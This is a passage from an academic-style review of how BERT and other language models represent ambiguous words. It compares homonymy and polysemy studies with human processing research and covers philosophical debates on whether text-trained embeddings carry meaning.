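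Haber and Poesio (2021), in *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, tested 28 nouns in short sentences that began with the ambiguous word, such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief" and "The newspaper lies on the kitchen table". Online raters scored the similarity between uses of a word on a scale from 0 to 1. Uses of a polysemous word averaged 0.89 when they shared a sense and 0.73 when they didn't, while the unrelated meanings of homonyms averaged 0.17. Cosine similarities from BERT-base correlated with the ratings at 0.64, and those from BERT-large at 0.69.

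The clear contrast between homonyms and other words probably raises BERT's correlation here. In an earlier study by Haber and Poesio, the correlation for BERT-base was only 0.21. They attribute the later rise partly to adding homonyms, and partly to more data and the replacement of unstable or noisy items. Telling a homonym's meanings apart is easier than ranking the related senses of "newspaper", and one overall correlation covers both tasks.

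Cevoli, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Shades of meaning*, used the most text, running about 2.6 million passages of about 100 words each from the British National Corpus through BERT-large. The 641 target words came from earlier psychology experiments. Words with several meanings or senses had more widely spread vectors than unambiguous words, which agrees with Garí Soler and Apidianaki's finding.

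The researchers then examined the homonym "bark" and the polysemous "shade", with 500 passages for each. They used Italian translations as a rough guide to the senses, since Italian has different words for a dog's bark and a tree's. Three English speakers also labelled the passages. A simple classifier trained on the human labels for half the passages identified the sense of "bark" in the other half with 98% accuracy, and that of "shade" with 84%. These scores aren't directly comparable, because "bark" had two possible labels and "shade" had fourteen. The result for "shade" could be the greater achievement, depending on how common each sense is.

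The cosine similarities look much less impressive. Across both words, similarity averaged 0.56 between uses with the same label and 0.50 between uses with different labels.

### Do natural sentences explain the difference?

Trott and Bergen suggest that BERT distinguished homonyms from polysemous words in Nair and colleagues' study because the sentences came from real text. In Trott and Bergen's own sentences, often only one word, such as "fruit" or "wooden", indicated the meaning. The table compares the four studies.

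| Study | Sentences | What the researchers compared | Size of correlation with people | Homonyms further apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trott and Bergen | written, one word changed | single uses | 0.58 | no clear difference |
| Nair and colleagues | natural | sense averages | 0.57 | yes |
| Haber and Poesio | written, everything after the noun changed | single uses | 0.64 (BERT-base) | yes |
| Cevoli and colleagues | natural, about 100 words | single uses | not measured | slightly (one word of each kind) |

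Haber and Poesio's results suggest that natural text isn't the whole explanation, because BERT gave homonyms clearly lower similarities than polysemous words even in their short, artificial sentences. Natural text could still be part of the explanation, since a phrase like "fired its editor in chief" gives BERT several clues, while Trott and Bergen's sentences each give only one.

Averaging is another possible explanation, since Nair and colleagues compared centroids and Trott and Bergen compared single uses. An average cancels much of what is particular to each sentence. For vectors of length one and many uses per sense, the similarity of two centroids is roughly

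cos(centroid A, centroid B) ≈ average similarity between the senses ÷ average similarity within a sense

Cevoli and colleagues' figures show how much difference averaging can make. For "bark", the average similarity between uses is 0.49 across meanings and 0.57 within them. For "shade", the figures are 0.51 and 0.55. The average distance between individual uses with different meanings is therefore almost the same for both words, at 0.51 for "bark" and 0.49 for "shade". Dividing the similarity across meanings by the similarity within them gives centroid similarities of about 0.86 for "bark" and 0.93 for "shade". The corresponding distances are 0.14 and 0.07, so averaging the same sentences puts the meanings of "bark" about twice as far apart as the senses of "shade". The calculation is rough because it treats the many senses of "shade" as equally similar, but it shows that Nair and colleagues'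 result could come largely from averaging.

The choice of words also matters. Haber and Poesio's polysemous nouns mostly had very closely related senses, such as a newspaper as an object and as a company. Haber and Poesio note that many of Trott and Bergen's words had metaphorical senses, which people consider less alike. Such words are closer to homonyms, so BERT had a smaller difference to detect between the polysemous words and the homonyms.

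Trott and Bergen combined BERT with ELMo when they tested for a difference between homonyms and polysemous words. In Haber and Poesio's data, the average similarity between different senses was lower for homonyms than for polysemous words by 0.05 in ELMo, 0.09 in BERT-base and 0.20 in BERT-large. Including ELMo may therefore have hidden a difference that BERT would show on its own.

A direct test would be to collect ratings for single natural sentences and compute distances with and without averaging. If natural text is what helps BERT, it should separate homonyms from polysemous words better in those sentences than in one-word variations, even without averaging.

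### New senses that follow a pattern

Some pairs of related senses recur across many words. "Chicken", "lamb" and "salmon" can each mean an animal or its meat, and "glass" and "cup" can each mean a container or its contents. Linguists call this regular polysemy. Researchers can use it to test whether BERT has learned how such senses relate across words, or only the senses of each individual word.

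Haber and Poesio tested whether words of the same type, such as "newspaper" and "magazine", show the same pattern of similarity between their senses. For instance, if people consider a newspaper's content closer to the printed object than to the company, they might judge the senses of "magazine" the same way. The correlation between words of the same type was 0.53 for people's ratings but only 0.27 for BERT-large. The model partly reproduced the pattern, and did better for some types, such as words that name both an animal and its meat, than for others.

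Temerko, Garcia and Gamallo (2025), in *A Continuous Approach to Metaphorically Motivated Regular Polysemy in Language Models*, tested new senses of existing words. Many English words for body parts can also refer to parts of objects, as in the leg of a table. "Knee" normally can't, but "the knee of the chair" is easy to understand. Other sentences followed no existing pattern, such as one about painting "the curry of the controller", and others used established senses, such as the tongue of a shoe. People had rated how acceptable each of the 190 sentences was.

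The researchers compared these ratings with surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is to a model:

surprisal = −log(probability of the word in its context)

For BERT-base, surprisal had a correlation of −0.65 with acceptability, so people tended to reject words to which the model assigned low probability. RoBERTa-large had the strongest correlation, at −0.78. Two Llama 3 models, with three and eight billion parameters, matched BERT-base at −0.65 despite being far larger. Surprisal from RoBERTa-large and the larger Llama model also differed clearly between established senses, new senses that fit a pattern, and nonsensical uses.

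People's ratings also separated patterns with low, medium and high regularity. The two models distinguished the least regular patterns from the others, but not the medium ones from the most regular.

Surprisal can't show whether a model has learned the patterns. "Curry" is improbable in a sentence about a controller simply because the two words seldom occur together, and "knee" may be less surprising next to "chair" because "knee" resembles "leg". A stricter test would compare new and nonsensical uses whose words occur together equally often.

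Temerko and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each word's vector and the average vector of its sentence. This similarity correlated positively with acceptability for some models and layers and negatively for others, with no clear trend even after correcting for oversized coordinates. Again, the predictions match human judgements more consistently than a simple measure of distance. But this measure compares a word with its sentence rather than with another use of the same word, so the result provides little evidence about how BERT arranges senses.

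### Interference in people

Human readers also have trouble with words that have a second sense. When the context supports a word's less common meaning, people read the word more slowly than an equally common unambiguous word. Keith Rayner and other researchers have studied this delay, called the subordinate bias effect, by tracking eye movements. *The Processing of Lexical Ambiguity*, a study of Greek children and adults, notes that the effect appears only when one meaning is much more common than the other. In word-association tests, people should give the rarer meaning only about 10% of the time. The ambiguous and unambiguous words also need to match in total frequency, so that an unfamiliar spelling can't explain the delay. A more likely explanation is that the common meaning competes with the rarer one, even though the context doesn't support it.

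Recent experience can change how readily people think of each meaning of an ambiguous word. In a method that Rodd and colleagues developed, people hear a sentence that uses the less common meaning of such a word, such as "The farmer moved the sheep into the pen". Later, the researchers test how those people interpret "pen". According to *EPS mid-career prize*, the aim is to see whether a single encounter has a measurable effect.

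*Learning about the meanings of ambiguous words* found that encountering a word's less common meaning once in a spoken story made that meaning more available afterwards. A whole sentence separated the word from the clue to its meaning, so listeners had to carry information across the story. *Listeners and Readers Generalize Their Experience With Word Meanings Across Modalities* found that such encounters bias later interpretation to a similar extent whether people hear or read the word each time. The change therefore seems to affect the meaning itself more than its link to a particular sound or spelling.

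BERT has no equivalent of this lasting effect. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so a sentence about sheep can't change how it represents "pen" in a later text unless both are in the same input. In the joined sentences, cues for a second sense pulled a word's vector towards that sense. This is more like a person meeting conflicting cues within one text.

*Processing and Representation of Ambiguous Words in Chinese Reading* reports reading times for sentences whose first part favoured one meaning of an ambiguous word and whose later part either confirmed that meaning or required another. When the first part favoured the common meaning, readers spent an average of 362 milliseconds in total on a homonym if the later part confirmed that meaning, and 439 if it required the rarer one. For polysemous words, the increase was smaller, from 359 to 384. The time readers spent on the word before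 first moving on hardly changed, so the extra time came from going back to it.

The larger increase for homonyms may still be compatible with Trott and Bergen's finding that changing sense slows people equally for both kinds of word. The Chinese figures aren't adjusted for how far apart the meanings are, and unrelated meanings usually occur in less similar contexts. The averages are also fairly uncertain, with standard errors of about 16 to 24 milliseconds.

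Rodd and colleagues have proposed a mechanism that could make homonyms harder to process than polysemous words. In their computer simulation, which Cevoli and colleagues describe, a network given a homonym starts in a blend of its unrelated meanings and takes time to settle on one. The senses of a polysemous word overlap, so the network settles more easily. This would also explain why people are quicker to recognize words with many related senses. The blend is temporary in the simulation, but nothing in BERT's design requires its vector to settle on one meaning, so the vector can still lie between two senses after the twelfth layer.

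## Does blurred geometry show that embeddings lack human-like meaning?

A human reader usually settles on one meaning of "bank" within a fraction of a second, whereas BERT's vector for the word can still lie between two meanings after the last layer. One might conclude that embeddings don't capture meaning as people know it. Written out, the argument is:

1. If embeddings capture human-like meaning, they divide a word's uses where people do.
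2. BERT's embeddings do not divide a word's uses where people do.
3. So embeddings do not capture human-like meaning.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows for BERT, but extending it to other embeddings requires further argument. The premises are hard to assess without knowing where people divide a word's uses and how vectors must be arranged to count as divided.

### Where people divide a word's uses

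The first premise assumes that people draw definite boundaries between a word's uses, which some dictionary writers doubt. The title of Kilgarriff (1997), *I don't believe in word senses*, comes from a remark by the lexicographer Sue Atkins at a workshop in 1994.

Kilgarriff describes how modern lexicographers decide on a word's senses. They call up lines of text that contain the word, sort similar lines into groups, and only then work out what each group shares and write a definition. A use gets its own numbered sense if it is frequent enough and hard enough to predict from the word's other uses, though the thresholds vary between dictionaries. Publishers also want tidy lists of senses, partly because people use dictionaries to settle arguments. Kilgarriff concludes that the lines of text are the basic facts and that senses exist only relative to a purpose.

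The word "handbag", for example, has one sense in a learner's dictionary. Of its 715 occurrences in the British National Corpus, a couple of dozen stretch that sense or fall outside it. In several, the handbag is a weapon, and a football manager describes a scuffle between players as "handbags at 10 paces". Briefcases would make equally good weapons, but "briefcases at ten paces" doesn't have the same meaning, so the association belongs to the word as well as the object. A lexicographer could reasonably list the weapon use separately or leave it out. An embedding that put these uses at the edge of the main region, with no gap, would represent the word quite well.

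Linguists have tried to find boundaries between senses without relying on dictionaries. One test uses sentences like "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes". Both women may have brought a fish, or both a weapon, but the sentence can't mean one of each, so "pike" is ambiguous. "Tom raised his hand and so did Dick" is fine if one raised his left hand and the other his right, so "hand" is just unspecific. Kilgarriff objects that the test works on words nobody was unsure about. It helps much less with "Ellen bought some beans, and so did Harry", if Ellen bought plants and Harry bought food.

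The answers can also change with the wording. In an example that Trott and Bergen take from the linguist David Tuggy, "I'm painting and Ben is too" sounds odd if one person is painting a portrait and the other is painting stripes on a road, but not if the sentence is about trying to get the colour on evenly. Geeraerts (1993), in *Vagueness's puzzles, polysemy's vagaries*, compared logical, linguistic and definitional tests and found that they can contradict one another. The problem matters in philosophy too, because philosophers have used such tests to assess whether words like "pain" and "knowledge" cover more than one thing, as Liebesman and Magidor (2022) explain in *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication*.

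In *Do Word Meanings Exist?*, Hanks (2000) draws on more than 30 years of writing and editing definitions to propose that a word has a "meaning potential" rather than a list of senses. This potential is a set of components that a particular use may or may not activate. For the financial "bank", they include being an institution, being a large building and keeping things safe. The phrase "blood bank" activates the last of these without involving money. No component is necessary, and a use can activate several at once.

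The main components of meaning for the verb "check" are inspecting something and making it stop or slow down. Hanks quotes a sentence about European bodies with "very little checking power", where both apply and an ordinary reader has no reason to choose between them. A vector halfway between the two sense centroids would represent that use accurately, but a nearest-centroid rule would have to assign it to one sense. If the annotator had picked the other, the evaluation would count the assignment as an error.

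### Some boundaries are real

*Towards a cognitive analysis of polysemy, ambiguity, and vagueness*, an article in *Cognitive Linguistics*, argues that unreliable tests don't rule out a real distinction in the mind. Trott and Bergen make the same point and suggest that linguists may need better tests or better ways of weighing the existing ones.

Hanks's own data also limit the sceptical case. In a random sample of 1,000 uses of the noun "bank", Hanks found none in which the riverside and financial meanings were equally plausible, so the true rate is probably below about 0.3%. Hanks regards the two as different words with the same spelling, so the doubts about senses mainly concern the different uses of each word.

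Evidence from people's behaviour supports the same conclusion. A change of sense slows readers down by more than BERT's distances predict, and people's ratings of relatedness drop sharply across clear sense boundaries. Kilgarriff also describes priming experiments, in which people recognize a word faster after hearing a related one. Hearing "bank" on its own speeds up recognition of both "river" and "money". When "bank" is heard in a sentence that suits only one meaning, the word related to the other meaning loses this advantage after 50 to 200 milliseconds.

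Related senses behave differently. In a 1992 experiment that Kilgarriff summarizes, the word "firm" made "solid" easier to recognize even when the context called for the sense of "strict". It didn't make "strict" easier to recognize when the context called for "solid". The central sense, "solid", apparently remained active when people needed "strict". The researcher warned that results varied a lot between words and between people, but this asymmetry is hard to explain if the mind stores senses as a list of independent entries.

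A more defensible first premise would therefore be that embeddings with human-like meaning separate a word's uses as sharply or as gradually as people do. Then continuous regions for "check" or "firm" could be evidence that BERT's embeddings have human-like meaning, while a continuous region joining the two meanings of "bank" would be evidence against it.

After failing to find clear clusters, Yenicelik and colleagues similarly ask whether BERT might have a more flexible notion of meaning than WordNet's hard distinctions allow. This can't be determined from their results, because they tested "bank" along with words like "run" and "down", whose uses are much harder to divide, and reported an average over several words. A separate score for "bank" would have been more useful here.

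### When a moving vector is correct

Some of the movement in BERT's vectors is clearly appropriate. The word "skilled" refers to different abilities when it describes a surgeon than when it describes a carpenter, while "French" means the same thing for both. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested whether adjective vectors reflect this difference in *Systematic polysemy in adjective-noun combination in contextual word embeddings*.

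The researchers compared an adjective's vectors in pairs of sentences that differed only in the noun, such as "Robert is a skilled surgeon" and "Robert is a skilled carpenter". In all four models, from the BERT and RoBERTa families, the vectors changed least for adjectives like "French", more for those like "tall", whose standard depends on the noun, still more for those like "skilled", and most for those like "alleged". When the researchers changed the person's name instead of the noun, the differences between types of adjective disappeared.

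They also trained two linear probes to predict an adjective's final vector, one from the adjective's initial vector alone and the other from the initial vectors of both the adjective and the noun. Adding the noun's vector improved predictions for adjectives like "skilled" but not for those like "French". A finite list of senses for "skilled" would need an entry for every activity that someone can be good at, so one would want its vector to shift with the noun, without fixed boundaries between senses.

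The nouns' vectors fit the theory less well. According to one account in semantics, "fake gun" makes sense only because "fake" stretches the meaning of "gun" to include things that aren't guns. Nouns' vectors should therefore change most after adjectives like "fake". In BERT-large, they changed about equally after every type of adjective, and in one RoBERTa model they changed most after adjectives like "French". Goodale and Mascarenhas suggest that stereotypes could be responsible, since people may picture a communist accountant and a capitalist accountant differently. If so, the nouns' vectors mix information about meaning with information about the kinds of people the phrases bring to mind.

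### Whether the boundary is missing from BERT

Whether the second premise is true depends on what it means to divide a word's uses. If it means leaving a gap between them, the premise fits most of the evidence, since clustering algorithms rarely find the senses without help. But if it means that a flat surface can separate the uses, the premise is largely false for clear differences in meaning. In the study by Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan, a classifier trained on BERT's vectors almost always told unrelated meanings apart, and it tended to confuse senses that people also consider similar.

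Small cosine distances are weak evidence against this, because one oversized coordinate and the word's own identity make all of its vectors look similar. Joining two sentences raised the error rate to about 8%, which is a real failure, but most keywords were still closer to the correct sense.

A defender of the premise can reply that a probe's success shows only that the information is available. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, citing a 2019 survey by Belinkov and Glass.

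Suppose that one number in the vector for "bat" is +1 for the animal and −1 for the club, but every later step of the network multiplies it by zero. A probe could identify the sense perfectly from that number, but deleting it wouldn't change BERT's predictions. The vector would contain information about the word's sense that the model wouldn't use.

To test whether BERT uses a difference in sense, researchers can change a word's vector and see how the predictions change. Karidi and colleagues did this at BERT's input, where changing the vector for "in" switched the predictions between places and times. BERT's predictions can therefore depend on a difference in sense. But most measurements of blur use the vectors that the layers output, and some differences between those vectors may have no effect on predictions.

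Ait Hou and Hwa's test on GPT-2 suggests that when the model uses information about a word's sense, it relies only partly on the neurons that show that information most clearly. A closer test for BERT would remove, from a middle layer, the direction that separates two senses, then check whether the model's predictions for a nearby blank still fit the right sense. Removing random directions of the same size would serve as a control.

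Similar vectors can also lead to very different predictions, so a clear boundary in the output need not appear as a gap between vectors. The evidence therefore supports the second premise well for gaps and cosine distances, but only weakly for the distinctions BERT can draw between unrelated meanings.

### From BERT to other embeddings

The conclusion could mean that some embeddings lack human-like meaning, or that all of them do. A failure in BERT alone would be enough to show that some do, but extending the conclusion to all embeddings requires a reason to think that every other model has the same fault.

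Other language models with BERT's general design also mix context into each word's vector and learn without sense labels. Neither feature requires a gap between senses, so continuous regions are probably common in these models too.

The details vary too much between models to assume more than that. BERT-large separates homonyms from polysemous words better than BERT-base does, and models with nearly the same design separate senses best at different depths. In several newer models, the vectors for two senses move closer together in the late layers while the predictions move further apart. The best current systems choose the right WordNet sense about 95% of the time when given the options. That score doesn't measure how their vectors are arranged, but if their vectors blur senses too, the blurring does little harm to their accuracy on ordinary text.

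Researchers have also built embeddings with a separate vector for every WordNet sense. These match WordNet's divisions perfectly because WordNet determined how many vectors there would be. Few people would say that this alone gives them human-like meaning. Clear boundaries between senses may be necessary for such meaning, but they can't be enough.

### Four claims about human-like meaning

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "captures human-like meaning", which can refer to at least four different claims. The table lists the findings relevant to each.

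| Claim | Relevant findings | Result for BERT |
|---|---|---|
| The vectors carry information about sense | Nearest-centroid rules and probes | Yes for clear differences, less reliably for fine ones |
| Distances between vectors match human judgements | Ratings and arrangements of senses | Partly, with correlations of about 0.57 to 0.69 |
| The model processes ambiguity as people do | Response times, priming and joined sentences | Some resemblance, with clear differences |
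| Its words mean or refer as ours do | None of these | Not tested |

Evidence for one claim about embeddings is often weak evidence for another. Vectors could fully encode a word's sense even if the distances between them were unrelated to people's judgements. BERT-large's closer match with people's ratings, for example, didn't extend to their response times.

The drift in joined sentences is mainly evidence about how BERT processes text. It is limited evidence that BERT differs from people, because the 2019 study did not include human readers, who might also have struggled with some of the pairs.

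The claim about reference concerns whether a word is connected to anything in the world. Ratings, probes and response times don't test this, because they only show how a system groups the word's uses.

### Meaning as a link to the world

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them. With E for the set of expressions and I for the set of intents, it is

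M ⊆ E × I

M is a collection of pairs. One pair might be "Open the window!" and the speaker's wish that someone open a particular window. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it.

A second relation, C, pairs expressions with their conventional meanings, the part of meaning that stays constant across all their uses. Conventional meanings also have to connect with something outside language, for instance so that people can check whether a sentence is true. Text contains only the expressions, and Bender and Koller conclude that this isn't enough to learn what either relation pairs them with.

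They illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. The octopus knows no English, but it learns to predict how one islander will answer the other, then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It manages small talk, and it can respond to instructions for building a coconut catapult with "Cool idea, great job!", because that answer followed similar messages before. But when the other islander is being chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus has no idea what the words refer to.

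Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, reach a similar verdict from psychology. They describe a word's meaning as a pointer to a concept, which is connected to perception, action and the rest of a person's knowledge. Someone who says "That knife is dirty" at dinner has recognized an object and a problem with it, and may get a clean knife as a result. Lake and Murphy grant that language models are fairly good at predicting which words people consider similar. They ask for five further abilities:

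- describing a scene, or understanding a description of one
- choosing words to suit one's goals
- responding properly to requests
- understanding new combinations, such as "apartment dog"
- changing one's beliefs because of what someone says

Their paper predates chat models that can describe photographs and carry out long series of instructions, so its conclusion about language systems in general is out of date. It still applies to BERT, which learned only from text. None of the five abilities is a test of whether the senses of an ambiguous word form separate clusters.

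### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that meaning depends on reference. "Justice" has no object to point to, and people understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine can exist. Even a concrete thing such as a postage stamp could be made of glass or exist only online, because its role in paying for and delivering letters is what makes it a stamp.

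This is an example of conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts. If the theory is right, a model that relates "stamp" to "letter", "payment" and "delivery" in the right ways has part of the meaning. A model can learn those relations from text because people who have the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement.

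They don't claim that language models have everything people have. Reference is one aspect of a word's role, which matters for some words and not for others, and the octopus doesn't know what coconuts look like. But they reject a sharp line between having meaning and having none. People had a meaningful concept of water before anyone knew its chemical formula, and discovering the formula enriched that concept.

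Others argue that a model's words could refer to things in the world even if the model perceives nothing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that the words could inherit their reference from the people who wrote the training text. A person can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because other speakers have used the name before. The same work cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

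This dispute is partly about definitions. If meaning is defined as a relation to intents, and text contains no intents, there is a strong case that a model can't learn meaning from text alone. But the same model can have a good deal of meaning if meaning consists largely of relations between concepts.

### A theory of meaning drawn from transformers

Grindrod (2024), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, asks what theory of word meaning would describe transformers such as BERT. A word starts with the same token vector wherever it appears, which acts as its core meaning, and attention then modifies that vector to suit the context. The modified vectors can fall anywhere within a region of the space. The resulting theory combines two accounts of the mental lexicon that people usually treat as rivals, one based on a shared core and the other on a continuous space.

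Grindrod's theory has the odd consequence of treating homonymy (unrelated meanings) like polysemy (related ones), whereas dictionary-like theories are criticised for doing the reverse. For example, BERT's token vector for "rock" covers both stone and music, and its nearest neighbours include "stone" (similarity 0.46), "pop" (0.37), "punk" (0.34) and "boulder" (0.34). Grindrod admits that this treatment is counterintuitive, but notes that a vector might also record that its word is ambiguous. In an earlier study of static vectors such as word2vec's, a classifier could detect from a single vector whether a word had more than one type of meaning.

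The theory depends on token vectors containing some meaning before the model processes context. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, tested this by sorting RoBERTa's 50,265 token vectors into 200 groups. They list 67 groups that clearly reflect meaning, including one for clothing, one for smells and one for family members. Others reflect spelling or grammar, or contain only symbols and pieces of words. This counts against the idea that all meaning comes from context. But the method puts every token in exactly one group, so it can't show how two unrelated meanings share a vector.

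Neither study proves that a model understands words as people do. Grindrod assumes that transformers interpret sentences and asks which theory would fit how they work. For readers who reject that assumption, Grindrod suggests treating the network as a scientific model of how interpretation could work. The theory makes a continuous space more plausible as a medium for meaning, but it doesn't show whether BERT's vectors have meaning in Bender and Koller's sense.

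### Why sense boundaries don't settle the dispute

Bender and Koller's objection would still apply if the boundaries between senses were perfect. Suppose their octopus had sorted every use of "bat" into two groups without error. It would know that some uses go with caves and others with baseball, but it still couldn't pick out either kind of bat from a row of objects. In their terms, it would have divided the uses of an expression correctly without learning what to pair either group with.

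Blurred boundaries don't show that embeddings lack reference, either. CLIP, the text encoder in the image generators that drew two kinds of bat, learned from pictures paired with captions, so its vectors have at least some connection to things outside language. The generators still mixed up the senses. People can also use a word like "check" to refer to something even when that use doesn't fall clearly under one sense.

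The arrangement of the vectors matters more to conceptual role theory. Piantadosi and Hill argue that one can't tell what a system means from its design or training data, only from how its internal states relate to one another. If "bank" in a sentence about a river kept strong links to loans and interest rates, its role would be partly wrong. That would be a reason to say the model has a poorer concept of a river bank than people do. But meaning comes in degrees on this view, so it wouldn't follow that the word had no meaning.

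Polysemy can make it hard to say what a word refers to. In "Inspectors reprimanded the school, which stands on the site of an old church," the word "school" appears once, but the inspectors reprimanded an institution, and what stands on the site is a building. This is a problem for externalist theories, which explain meaning through things in the world, because it is unclear what single thing "school" would refer to. *Polysemy and Philosophy* (Liu, 2025) includes Noam Chomsky's argument against externalist semantics among the debates in which polysemy plays a crucial role. Since the problem arises for human speakers too, it can't distinguish them from BERT.

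Perception might still help explain why people's sense boundaries are sharper than BERT's. In Trott and Bergen's hybrid theory, sense categories must come partly from something other than distance in the space of contexts. They mention the different sensory and physical experiences that go with different uses of a word as one possible source. BERT has no such experiences, which could in principle cause some of the blur. Evidence for this is lacking so far, because the effect of changing sense remained when Trott and Bergen controlled for how similar the senses were in perception and movement.
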